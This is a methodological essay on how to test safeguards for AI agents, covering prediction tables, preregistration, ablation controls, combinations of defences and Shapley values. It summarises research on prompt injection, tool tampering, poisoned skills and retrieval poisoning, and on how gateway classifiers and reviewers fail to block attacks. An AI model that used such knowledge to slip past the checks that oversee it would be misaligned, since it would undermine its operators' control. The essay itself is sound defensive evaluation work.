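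Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, used an imaginary theory of the weather to show how some predictions are riskier than others. Nobody would be impressed if the theory correctly predicted some rain next April, or more rain in April than in May. Correctly predicting rain on exactly seven days might get some attention, though it could be luck. But if the theory named the seven days and roughly how many inches would fall on each, people would take it seriously. Predicting that attack success will fall is much like predicting some rain in April. The prediction in the permission check's row is riskier because it specifies a fall of at least 30 points for one kind of attack and almost no change for another.

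Meehl (1967) argued that better experiments give physical theories a harder test but usually give psychological theories an easier one. Physicists predict a particular value, so more precise measurements make the prediction harder to pass, whereas psychologists often predict only a direction. Because almost no real difference is exactly zero, a large enough study will detect one, and it has a good chance of being in the predicted direction even if the theory is wrong. A team that tests a safeguard on 10,000 tasks could therefore confirm "attack success will fall" with a drop of half a percentage point, which is too small to matter. The team can prevent this by predicting a drop at least as large as the smallest one that would matter.

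A failed prediction can also be ambiguous. Meehl pointed out that researchers never test a theory alone, but together with assumptions about their instruments and about whether the experiment went as planned. If the input filter appears to have no effect on attack success, the filter may be useless, the agent may never have opened the infected forms, or the scoring program may have missed successful attacks. The team should test these assumptions separately, for example by checking that the unprotected agent read the planted text and that the filter ran on every form.

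Meehl worried that scientists were playing "heads I win, tails you lose" when they accepted a theory after a success but blamed their assumptions after a failure. The philosopher Deborah Mayo disagrees in the blog post named after that phrase, arguing that if an experiment had little chance of detecting an effect, finding one can be good evidence even though missing it would have shown very little. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), Mayo says that data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it passes a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. In the invented example, a passive agent would produce "violations fall, utility holds" only 5% of the time, so that result is a severe test of whether the safeguard merely makes the agent passive. A passive agent would produce "violations fall" 85% of the time, so that result is not a severe test.

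William Cochran reported in 1965 that Ronald Fisher, when asked how to get from association to causation in observational studies, said to make theories elaborate. Fisher meant that researchers should work out as many consequences of a causal hypothesis as they can and check each one. For experiments without random assignment, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell recommended measuring outcomes that the treatment should not affect but other influences would. The column for attacks on addresses provides such an outcome for the permission check. If a change in the model or the task set made all attacks less successful, the results in that column would change too.

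### Explaining a result after seeing it

*APEX* (2026) shows how an ablation can produce a striking result without testing a prediction. APEX is a defence against prompt injection that turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions before the agent reads any outside data. One component, WRAP, rejects an action unless that list and the evidence collected during the run justify it. Another, PLANT, puts unpredictable decoy tokens where no legitimate step should pick them up. If a token appears in a proposed action, the agent has used information it shouldn't have. A third component, Safe Continuation, helps the agent resume the task after a rejection.

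The ablation removed each component in turn on three benchmarks. Their attacks hide instructions in tool results and add malicious tools (ASB-OPI), tamper with tools and their descriptions (MCPTox), or hide instructions in packaged skills (SkillInject). Attack success was:

| Arm | ASB-OPI | MCPTox | SkillInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.80% | 36.20% | 28.89% |
| Full APEX | 0% | 0% | 0.56% |
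| Without WRAP | 57.60% | 4.15% | 2.22% |
| Without PLANT | 0% | 6.45% | 3.33% |
| Without Safe Continuation | 0% | 1.11% | 3.89% |

On ASB-OPI, removing WRAP raised attack success from 0% to 57.60%, almost as high as with no defence, while removing PLANT changed nothing. The paper's explanation is that these attacks probably rely on unauthorised tools or actions, which WRAP can reject directly, while PLANT matters more when the action itself looks legitimate. This is plausible, and it could have been a good prediction, because the benchmark's malicious tools were visible before the test. But the study asked only how the components contribute individually and jointly, which is an open question that no result could contradict. Different results would have led to a different explanation.

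The explanation also doesn't account for some results. According to the explanation, Safe Continuation provides little or no security benefit, but on SkillInject, removing it raised attack success more than removing either of the other components. Removing PLANT on SkillInject also cut utility under attack from 78.89% to 48.33%, which the discussion of the ablation does not explain. These results could be due to chance or could be signs of something important. A prediction table would at least have shown that they were unexpected.

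The next study could still test this explanation as a hypothesis. A researcher could sort new attacks into those that call an unauthorised tool and those that change a permitted action, such as by altering the recipient of a payment. If the explanation is right, removing PLANT should raise attack success only for attacks that change a permitted action.

### Preregistration for agent experiments

Readers can't tell from a finished paper whether a prediction came before the result. Preregistration solves this by having researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, outcome measures and planned analyses before they collect data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that agent research especially needs this because researchers have many choices and can try each one for a few cents. They can change the model, prompt wording, number of retries or treatment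 of refusals until they get the result they want, and then report only the last version.

To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency for a number seen earlier to pull an estimate towards it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could have picked a version to support almost any conclusion.

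Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative, and the range slightly overstates the problem because models may differ in how prone they are to anchoring. A researcher who reports all nine would be describing that difference. The danger is that a researcher reports only three of the nine because they agree.

Vaccaro's template asks researchers to record, before collecting data:

- the exact model versions and settings, and the full text of every prompt
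- the primary outcomes, the statistical tests and the rule for interpreting them
- the treatment of refused, malformed or filtered responses
- the model and prompt that will score the results, if a language model does the scoring
- every model and prompt variant in any test of robustness, with a promise to report all of them
- the pilot history, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypotheses

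The pilot history matters because a researcher who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that gave the expected result by chance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect measured safety, discarded the pilot it used to check its software. It also discloses that separate early probes, with 50 cases per condition, informed its hypotheses and so made its later results a weaker test of them. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) says which effects had already appeared in its pilot, and separates informal expectations from predictions that had a decision rule.

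Researchers can change a plan as long as they record when they changed it. Vaccaro's template allows staged designs if researchers write the rule for each change in advance, such as switching to harder tasks if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) registered forecasts of how often a model would misbehave in real use, then revised them after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The researchers later found errors, including a registered rate of 74 incidents per 100,000 responses that should have been 267.7, and published the original, revised and corrected results together.

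An honest record usually contains many wrong predictions. If a study reports that every prediction succeeded, either the predictions were very unlikely to fail or someone left out the failures. *Masked Erosion* (2026), which studies how self-improving agents lose safeguards, registered 177 predictions, of which 113 held, 9 held in part, 49 failed, and 6 could not be scored.

A dishonest researcher can still run the whole experiment first and register it afterwards. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register the experiment and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which they can't have tested in advance. Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with no real effect. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, only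 one did so on the new one.

The method is less suitable for choosing a safeguard for a particular product. The shop wants to know whether its check works with the model it already uses, and a safeguard's effects can vary greatly between models, as those of Anthropic's auto mode did. Failure on the next model would not disprove the original result. But a team that claims its safeguard works for agents in general should be willing to test it this way.

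### Fixing the conclusions in advance

Even with a registered analysis, researchers can describe a disappointing result in flattering language. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, dealt with this by registering the conclusions as well. The randomized study tested whether two language models write more similar programs from a psychological theory when they receive it as labelled instructions instead of connected prose. Its claim matrix listed the possible verdicts and the sentence that Panossian could publish under each:

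| Registered outcome | What the paper may say |
|---|---|
| The experiment broke an integrity rule | The study was invalid, for a stated reason, and supports no conclusion |
| The run was valid but failed at least one criterion | The hypothesis was not supported, followed by every failed criterion and estimate |
| The run was valid and met every criterion | A prewritten statement of what the study found, and nothing beyond it |

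Another table fixed how to interpret mixed patterns. For instance, if only one of the two main measures improved, Panossian could interpret that pattern but could not call it support.

The results were mixed. The hypothesis would count as supported only if 27 criteria held in each of two stages under each of two scoring methods, and only 19 of the 108 evaluations passed. In one stage, the measure of how much closer the two models' programs became was 0.517 under one scoring method (p = 0.001), well above the registered minimum of 0.15, and 0.069 under the other (p = 0.028), below it. Without the matrix, the paper could easily have presented 0.517 as its main result. Panossian instead published the registered sentence saying that the hypothesis "was not supported" and reported both numbers.

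Panossian still had to use some judgment despite the matrix. Three runs in that stage timed out while checking stored files, and Panossian repeated them. The registered rules allowed only one attempt, so on a literal reading the stage was invalid. Panossian reported it as valid but unsupported, reasoning that the timeouts had not affected the data. That seems reasonable, but the rules were supposed to settle such decisions beforehand. The requirement that all 108 evaluations pass is also so strict that a real and useful effect could fail to meet it.

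A team testing a safeguard can use a simpler matrix that gives each important pattern its own sentence. For the shop's permission check, it might look like this:

| Result | Sentence the team will report |
|---|---|
| The check did not run on every payment, or the agent never read the planted text | The test was invalid. |
| Attacks on payments fall by 30 points or more, attacks on addresses do not move, and every loss is within its limit | The check blocks forbidden payments at an acceptable cost. |
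| Attacks on payments fall by 30 points or more and attacks on addresses do not move, but benign utility falls by more than 2 points | The check blocks forbidden payments but costs ordinary customers too much. |
| Both kinds of attack fall, and so does benign utility | The agent may have become passive, and the study does not show that the check works as intended. |
| Attacks on payments fall by less than 30 points | The check does not prevent enough attacks to be worth installing. |
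| The data are too few to tell which of these happened | The study is inconclusive. |

### Whether registration hampers exploration

Some researchers object that registration hinders discovery, since many of the most interesting findings about language models came from people trying things without a plan. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore and report whatever they find, as long as they label it as exploratory. A surprising result that later passes a registered test is also more convincing than one that researchers present as if they had expected it all along.

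Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments need registration more than expensive ones, because cost no longer limits how many setups researchers can try. This responds to another objection, which Vaccaro quotes from John Horton and colleagues, that there is little point in registering an experiment that costs one dollar and takes 30 seconds. Anyone who doubts the result can run the experiment again, but that only shows that the published setup gives the same result, not how many other setups the researchers tried first.

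Vaccaro is right that registration doesn't rule out exploration, but registering predictions takes time, and a team that has never tested a safeguard may not know enough to fill in a prediction table. Such a team should explore first. It can set aside half of its tasks, try whatever it likes on the other half, and register its predictions before running anything on the tasks it set aside. This leaves a smaller sample for the final test.

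## Deciding what it means to remove a safeguard

Every row of a prediction table compares an agent that has a safeguard with one that doesn't. To build the agent without it, an engineer has to decide what happens to the inputs the safeguard would have handled, and that decision can affect the result more than the safeguard does.

Suppose the shop's input filter passes clean return forms, blocks those that obviously contain attacks, and sends 100 uncertain ones to a slower, more careful classifier. Ninety of the 100 contain attacks. The classifier blocks 80 of those and lets through the other ten, along with all ten harmless forms. If switching the classifier off means letting uncertain forms through, the ablation will show that the classifier stops 80 attacks. If it means blocking them, the ablation will show that the classifier lets through ten more harmless forms and ten more attacks. The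 shop may also have a fallback for when the classifier is offline, such as sending uncertain forms to an employee, in which case the ablation compares the classifier with the employee.

### Four operations called ablation

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, distinguish four operations that researchers all report as ablation:

| Operation | What the experimenter does | Question it answers |
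|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Switches the component off and sends its inputs elsewhere | How would the system behave without this component? |
| Substitution | Runs the component as usual but overwrites its answer with a constant | How much do the component's answers matter? |
| Repair | Corrects a known fault in the component | Does the system improve when this component improves? |
| Transplant | Puts a different, stronger component in the same place | Would a better component help here? |

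Deletion also removes the rules for selecting the component's inputs and handling its answers. Substitution leaves both rules in place, so any change in the results comes from the answers alone. Replacing the shop's permission check with one that approves every call is a substitution.

### The BARBICAN experiment

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş applied all four operations to BARBICAN, their research group's gateway between an agent and its tools. Its early stages score each input. Inputs that score between two thresholds go to a small neural classifier called the arbitrator. The gateway blocks any input the arbitrator labels "malicious". It also blocks those labeled "benign" unless a release rule admits them, because BARBICAN is fail-closed, meaning it blocks anything left unresolved.

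The test used 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The unaltered gateway blocked 80.67% of the attacks. It sent the arbitrator 7,453 prompts, 96.82% of which were attacks. The arbitrator labelled 1,342 of these prompts benign, but the gateway released only 12.

The researchers then deleted the arbitrator under three readings of "off":

| Reading of "off" | What happens to the 7,453 prompts | Decisions changed |
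|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | They continue as if the gateway had allowed them | 674 |
| Block everything unresolved | They stay in review without a verdict | 135 |
| Use the gateway's own fallback | The gateway treats them as malicious | 12 |

When the gateway let every prompt through, a later check still blocked 6,767 of them. The other 686 were released, including the 12 that the intact gateway had already released. Of the 674 new releases, 673 were attacks, so a conventional ablation table would credit the arbitrator with stopping 673 attacks.

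Blocking everything unresolved should have changed only the 12 earlier releases. It changed 135 decisions because one of the gateway's release rules also admits some inputs that have no verdict. With the fallback, the gateway did slightly better without the arbitrator, because it blocked the 12 prompts it had previously released, all attacks. The largest figure is 56 times the smallest, for the same component on the same prompts.

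Substituting a fixed verdict showed the arbitrator's effect much more clearly. With the verdict fixed at "malicious", the gateway again blocked those 12 attacks, and no other decisions changed. With the verdict fixed at "benign", it released 140 more attacks and no harmless prompts. The arbitrator's verdicts could therefore affect at most 152 decisions, about 2% of the prompts it received, and all 152 were attacks. Most of the 674 changes came from moving the prompts out of review, where the gateway blocks by default.

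### Why a better classifier could hardly help

The limit of 152 is an example of a general bound. Let *B* be the set of inputs that reach a stage and π the share of them that are attacks. Let *A* be the inputs in *B* that the system would release after a "benign" verdict, with *A*_ben the harmless ones and *A*_mal the attacks. The vertical bars mean "the number of inputs in". Then:

- Changing the stage's verdicts can change at most |*A*| decisions.
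- Compared with blocking everything in *B*, any classifier can gain at most |*A*_ben| correct decisions, which is never more than (1 − π)|*B*|.
- Compared with the better of the two constant verdicts, it can gain at most the smaller of |*A*_ben| and |*A*_mal|.

The system blocks every input outside *A* regardless of the classifier's verdict, so the verdict matters only inside *A*. There, releasing a harmless input adds one correct decision and releasing an attack removes one. This assumes that the stage affects only the inputs it receives, that one decision doesn't influence later ones, and that the release rule depends on the classifier's verdict but not its confidence.

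For BARBICAN, about 237 harmless prompts reached the arbitrator, which is the value of (1 − π)|*B*|. The release rule would not have released any of them, so |*A*_ben| is zero, and even a perfect classifier could do no better than a line of code that always returns "malicious".

The results of the repair and the transplant are consistent with this. The arbitrator had a fault in how it split text into tokens, and correcting that fault raised the arbitrator's AUC from 0.392 to 0.855. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing.) But the share of attacks that the gateway blocked fell slightly, from 80.67% to 80.34%. The repaired arbitrator returned "benign" about twice as often, and the gateway could act on that verdict only when the prompt was an attack.

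The researchers next replaced the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, a stronger public classifier. It correctly labelled 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway released none of them, and only 16 decisions changed in total. When they put the same classifier in an earlier stage that helps decide where inputs go, 1,015 decisions changed, and the gateway blocked more attacks and fewer harmless prompts. (With the classifier in both places, it blocked fewer attacks than before, since a safeguard's effect can depend on the others around it.)

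An arbitrator can be worth having in other systems. In the researchers' simulation of a series of checks using public classifiers, 3,541 inputs reached the arbitrator, and slightly under half were attacks. A "benign" verdict could release 2,009 of them, 1,231 harmless and 778 malicious. On these, the arbitrator made 519 more correct decisions than always answering "benign", the better constant verdict, would have. That is two thirds of the maximum possible gain of 778. Deletion and substitution gave effects of similar size in this system, so a deletion result isn't always misleading, but readers need to know what the stage received and what it could release to tell whether it is.

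The BARBICAN study is a preprint about its authors' own system, and the project's own generator produced 82% of the prompts. The researchers scored decisions on prompts and did not run an agent through tasks. None of this affects the bound, which follows from the assumptions, but it is much less certain how often real defences come close to it. The researchers found one independent case in the code of SAFEHARNESS, whose prompt policy Lin and colleagues tested. One of its stages uses a language model to check an input only after a text pattern has matched. The match alone sets the detection flag, so the model's verdict can't change it, although the model can still help by rewriting the text that the agent receives.

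### What published ablations leave out

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also examined how researchers evaluated 19 layered defences against prompt injection, including an earlier one of their own. Sixteen of the evaluations measured what components contributed by removing or isolating them. Only one fully stated what happened to the displaced inputs, and three stated it in part. Five tried another model in one of the stages, but none tried a constant verdict or reported what share of the inputs reaching a later stage were attacks.

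The 16 results may still be correct. The problem is most serious when a later stage receives only uncertain or flagged inputs, which the researchers could confirm for only seven of the 19 defences. The 19 are a sample rather than a systematic review, and the researchers used a language model to help classify them. Still, supplying the missing information would take one sentence, and the substitution requires only two more runs.

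### Controls for prompt instructions

A safeguard that isn't a classifier may have no verdict to overwrite, and removing it can also change other things. Deleting an instruction from the prompt, for example, makes the prompt shorter and may remove headings that organise the agent's answer. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of safety in agents' tool calls, compared the same prompt with and without safety instructions at the end. This comparison measures the effect of adding the whole passage, but it can't show whether the model responded to the rules or just to more text about being careful.

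A suitable control replaces the instruction with neutral text of equal length. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) replaced guidance on data science with guidance on arranging an office supply station, keeping the same format and a token count within 1% of the original. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a replacement that asked the model to read carefully or give a clear answer, depending on the task. Neither text is certain to be neutral. Instructions about office supplies could distract an agent, which would make the real instruction look better than it is, while a request to read carefully could itself prevent some mistakes. If a study has room for another arm, it should try both.

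Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, shows how much such a control can reveal. The study tested a prompt that makes a model list the evidence it has and lacks, then tells it not to give a firm diagnosis without enough evidence. On the cases used to test the controls, the rate of unsafe, overconfident answers was:

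| Prompt | Unsafe, overconfident answers |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 46.7% |
| Same headings, no instruction to hold back | 37.7% |
| Same headings, with the instruction to hold back | 22.9% |
| Same headings, with an instruction to commit to an answer | 79.8% |

With simple deletion, the whole drop of 23.8 points would appear to come from the safety prompt. The control separates this into 9.0 points from the headings and 14.8 from the instruction. However, the version without the instruction still included a question about whether the information was sufficient, which could make a model more cautious, so some of the 9.0 points may come from the prompt's content rather than its headings. These figures also come from a language model judge, and the overall effect was much smaller with a second judge.

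### Controls for reviewers

For a reviewer model, the natural control is a reviewer that always approves. The harness still calls the reviewer on every proposed action, waits for its answer and pays for it, then discards the answer and approves the action. If the real reviewer's comments go into the agent's conversation, the control should insert neutral comments of about the same length. Here is an invented result for the shop:

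| Arm | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 30% | 80% |
| Reviewer that always approves | 29% | 77% |
| Real reviewer | 12% | 76% |

Attack success fell by 18 points, 17 of which are due to the reviewer's judgements. But three of the four points lost in benign utility are lost even when the reviewer approves everything. Perhaps its comments are pushing the customer's first message out of the conversation, in which case the shop should fix the harness before making the reviewer more lenient.

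Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, ran an experiment of this kind on messages between agents. Zhu had other agents prepare a recommendation, froze it, and then tested how the last agent in the team acted on it. The tasks were ones the agent could complete safely without outside information. With the real message, the agent broke a rule 21.4% of the time and completed 96.5% of the ordinary versions of the tasks. Those rates were 5.0% and 65.9% with a neutral message in the same format, and 1.0% and 55.9% with no message. The neutral message therefore raised violations by about 4 percentage points and completion by 10, and comparing only the real message with no message would have attributed both increases to the recommendation. The tasks were artificial and allowed only one action, so the rates don't apply to working agents.

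A reviewer can also help by making the agent try again, whatever the review contains. An always-reject control tests this, with a limit on rejections so that the task can finish. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested something close to it with seven coding models. In some arms, the harness rejected the agent's claim to be finished and told it to keep working. In others, a separate model inspected the work and returned its findings. The ranges below cover the average results of the different versions of each design:

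| Benchmark and design | Gain in tasks solved | Cost relative to no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, rejection | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 1.60 to 1.76 times |
| Terminal-Bench, independent review | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 1.13 to 1.25 times |
| SWE-bench Verified, rejection | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.56 times |
| SWE-bench Verified, independent review | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.04 times |

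On SWE-bench Verified, telling the agent to continue helped about as much as a review but cost far more. A study whose only comparison was between review and no review could easily have credited the whole gain to the reviewer's findings. On Terminal-Bench, review did better than rejection without findings, which suggests that the findings were useful there.

Before running any of these arms, the team should check that each switch works as labeled. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) sent sixteen prepared calls through three versions of a harness. The version with no check allowed every call, the version with a verifier blocked every invalid call, and the version that asked for confirmation followed the user's answer whether or not the call was valid. The paper's main experiments had used an earlier harness whose confirmation prompt showed only the tool's name. In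 the shop, an employee approving a refund from such a prompt wouldn't see the amount or the recipient, so the experiment would provide little evidence about human approval done properly.

### Controls for a second pass

Some safeguards have the agent check and revise its own work in a second pass. This uses more tokens, which can improve results however the agent uses them, so the control should have the same token budget but no self-review. For questions with a single answer, a common control is to sample several answers and take the most frequent. An agent that sends refunds can do this only before it acts, for example by drafting several possible actions and carrying out the one it proposes most often.

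*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and found that two well-known methods of self-review did worse than repeated sampling when both used the same number of tokens. Even when both approaches started from the same sampled answers, letting the model choose one gave worse results than taking the most common one.

A second pass can also do harm that more tokens wouldn't explain. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), a second call corrected five answers on a set of mathematics problems and made one correct answer wrong. On a set of programming problems, it corrected four answers and made 51 correct ones wrong, reducing the share solved from 95.1% to 66.5% while using 2.7 times as many tokens.

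Experimenters should set the budgets before the run. Zhu warns against matching arms on the tokens they used, because the treatment can affect that number. On the shop's ten tasks, for example, most episodes in which the permission check blocked a payment took longer, so comparing only episodes of equal length would discard many of them. *Sample More, Reflect Less* avoids this by measuring how much compute each method uses and comparing the method's score with that of repeated sampling at the same compute, without dropping any episodes.

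The kind of token matched may also matter. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both sides equal budgets of thinking tokens and found that single agents did better. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) matched all generated tokens and found that a group of debating agents still did better. The two studies differ in other ways, so the choice of tokens may not explain the disagreement, but a report should state which tokens it matched.

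### When plain deletion is the right choice

Plain deletion is the right choice when the team has to decide whether to ship without the component, because nobody would ship a stand-in such as a reviewer that always approves or a prompt about office supplies. The arm without the safeguard should be the product the team would release, including its rule for displaced inputs, and the comparison should count any time and money saved. If BARBICAN's developers would replace the arbitrator with the gateway's own fallback, the relevant result is 12 changed decisions, all improvements, and one fewer classifier to run. The figure of 674 applies to a product that lets uncertain inputs through, which they presumably wouldn't release.

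Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, used deletion to test a language model critic that guides an automated search for prediction models. With a small model as the critic, the search did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets. The largest loss was 0.245 AUC, while even perfect guidance could have gained less than 0.01. The study's "random feedback" arm was a second random search, not a critic giving meaningless advice, so it can't show whether the content of the advice caused the harm. A team deciding whether to use that critic doesn't need to know the cause, because the search did better without it. On three of the datasets, Du and colleagues also gave the search more options and more rounds, and the harm almost disappeared. A team should therefore run the deletion with the number of options and rounds it plans to use in practice.

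## Choosing which combinations of safeguards to run

Most agents have several safeguards, so a team has to decide which combinations to compare. Suppose the shop tests its permission check (A) and its reviewer model (B), and measures the violation rate in all four combinations. These figures are invented:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 20% | 9% |
| With A | 8% | 6% |

The check lowers the violation rate by 12 points when used alone, but by only 3 when added to the reviewer. The reviewer lowers it by 11 points alone and by 2 when added to the check. The two safeguards stop many of the same forbidden actions, so whichever one the shop adds second has fewer left to stop. A team that runs only some of the four arms will miss some of these numbers and may draw a different conclusion about the same safeguard.

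### Five designs

These are the usual choices for *k* safeguards. Every arm also needs a definition of "off", because Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that this definition could change the result manyfold.

| Design | Number of arms | Arms for four safeguards | What it measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each safeguard alone, plus none | *k* + 1 | 5 | Each safeguard's effect with no others present | Whether the safeguards overlap |
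| Cumulative addition | *k* + 1 | 5 | What each step added, in one order | How the credit would change in another order |
| Leave-one-out | *k* + 1 | 5 | The loss from removing one safeguard from the full set | Safeguards that cover for each other |
| Full factorial | 2^*k* | 16 | Each safeguard's effect in every combination | Small effects, if each arm gets few episodes |
| Half-size factorial | 2^(*k* − 1) | 8 | Each safeguard's average effect across combinations | Which safeguards interact |

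If the shop tests each safeguard alone, the two effects sum to 23 points, more than the 20 points of violations it started with. With cumulative addition, the effects always sum to the correct total of 14, but the split depends on the order. The check gets 12 points and the reviewer 2 if the shop adds the check first, but the check gets 3 and the reviewer 11 if it adds the reviewer first. A developer can therefore make either safeguard look better by adding it first.

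Leave-one-out suits a team that has already installed every safeguard and wants to know which ones it could drop. Dropping only the check would raise the violation rate by 3 percentage points, and dropping only the reviewer would raise it by 2. A manager who sees these two small effects and drops both safeguards would raise the rate by 14 points, from 6% to 20%, rather than by the 5 points the separate effects add up to.

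The ablation of APEX described earlier used leave-one-out. On the MCPTox attacks, the effects of removing each of the three components sum to less than 12 points, although the full defence lowered attack success by 36. Either the components block many of the same attacks, or a part that the ablation never removed accounts for much of the reduction. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case of overlap, in which every agent in a team has an identical copy. Removing any one agent changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives them all zero credit.

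A large leave-one-out effect is easier to interpret. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) removed three design principles one at a time from an agent that solved 89% of its tasks. The success rate fell each time, dropping to 51% when the agent received raw logs instead of condensed ones. Condensing the logs therefore helped while the other two principles were in place, but the design can't show whether it would help without them. Smaller drops could be due to chance, because each version of the agent was run only once on 35 tasks.

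The effects of two safeguards are hard to compare when they were measured with different other safeguards in place. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), a study of guardrails for teams of agents, rule-based checks alone reduced attack success from 27.1% to 26.4%. Checks on the topics of messages reduced it from 7.8% to 5.1% when added to another guard. That 2.7-point reduction was harder to achieve than it looks, because the other guard had already stopped most of the attacks.

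### Interaction depends on the scale

The interaction is the amount by which one safeguard's effect changes when another is present. For two safeguards with violation rate *r*, it is:

*r*(both) − *r*(A) − *r*(B) + *r*(none) = 6 − 8 − 9 + 20 = +9 points

This is also the difference between the check's two effects (12 − 3) and between the reviewer's (11 − 2). A positive interaction on a metric that should be low, such as the violation rate, means that the pair achieves less than the sum of the single effects. So does a negative interaction on a metric that should be high, such as accuracy.

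The interaction could be zero only if the two safeguards together brought the violation rate down to 20 − 12 − 11 = −3%. Since that is impossible, the interaction was certain to be positive before anyone ran the fourth arm, so a positive interaction here isn't evidence that the safeguards have the same weaknesses.

A fairer comparison treats the safeguards as independent filters. The check alone lets through 8/20 of the violations, or 40%, and the reviewer alone lets through 9/20, or 45%. If the reviewer also let through 45% of the violations the check missed, the pair would let through 0.40 × 0.45 = 18% of the original violations, a rate of 3.6%. The actual rate is 6%. So 6.6 of the 9 points would appear even with independent filters, because adding their separate reductions double-counts the violations that both would stop. The other 2.4 points arise because the safeguards miss the same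 cases more often than independent filters would.

Both scales are useful. A shop that loses money on each violation should count points, while an engineer looking for a shared weakness should compare the result with independent filters. Calling safeguards "redundant" or "complementary" means little without stating which scale was used.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two safeguards that see the same inputs. If they let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the attacks, the share that passes both is:

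*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the filters' failures, which is zero for independent filters. For the shop's violations, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.49, assuming neither safeguard causes new ones. A second safeguard is still useful at that correlation if it stops something the first one misses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested seven safeguards around an older open model. Predictions based on testing each safeguard alone underestimated how many attacks would get through the full set, in every case where the data were precise enough to tell. The full set was predicted to wrongly refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it actually refused 83%. A team that plans to ship several safeguards together therefore has to test them together.

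Attack successes against two safeguards can be correlated even if the safeguards don't share a flaw, because some harmful requests are easier to get through than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that.

### Shapley values

A team that wants a single number for each safeguard can use the Shapley value, which averages a safeguard's effect over every order in which the team could have added the safeguards. The permission check gets (12 + 3)/2 = 7.5 points and the reviewer gets (11 + 2)/2 = 6.5, which sum to the 14 points that the pair removes.

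*Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters* (2026) gives the general formula. For safeguard *i* out of *k*, it is:

φ*ᵢ* = (1/*k*) Σ [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*k* − 1, |*S*|)

The sum covers every set *S* of the other safeguards, including the empty set. In the shop's case, *v*(*S*) is the number of points by which *S* reduces violations. C(*k* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of sets of the same size as *S*, and dividing by it gives each size the same total weight. With three safeguards, a safeguard's effect on its own and its effect alongside both others each get a weight of one third, and its effects alongside each one of the others get one sixth each.

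*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists the properties that, together, only Shapley values have. The values sum to the total effect, a safeguard that never changes the metric gets zero, and two interchangeable safeguards get equal credit. If a metric is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are also the sums of theirs.

These properties make the Shapley value a fair way to divide credit, but not a good way to decide what to keep. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this with two identical models that each score 1 alone and also score 1 together. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, although removing either one would not lower the score. Similarly, the shop would lose 3 points by dropping the permission check, not 7.5.

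Exact Shapley values also require every combination. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five parts of an agent: planning instructions, tools, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-reflection. A small model solved 24% of mathematics problems with all five parts and 43% with only tools, reasoning and reflection. Planning had a negative Shapley value. On a question-answering test, adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised a larger model's score by 0.072, though each of these results comes from a single run.

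### Two defences tested in every combination

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, 2026) tests three layers of defence around LightRAG, an open-source system that answers questions from documents and from a graph of relations it extracts from them. The test documents were UK building regulations with false material added. The retrieval layer admits only text from approved documents, the graph layer checks relations against a table of known values, and the generation layer withholds an answer if a checking model can't confirm it from the cited evidence.

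The main metric here is poisoned accuracy, the share of targeted questions that the system answered correctly, with refusals counted as wrong. Each arm covered 72 targeted questions, asked three times:

| Layers on | Poisoned accuracy | Attack success | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 15.7% | 0% |
| Retrieval | 85.7% | 2.3% | 0% |
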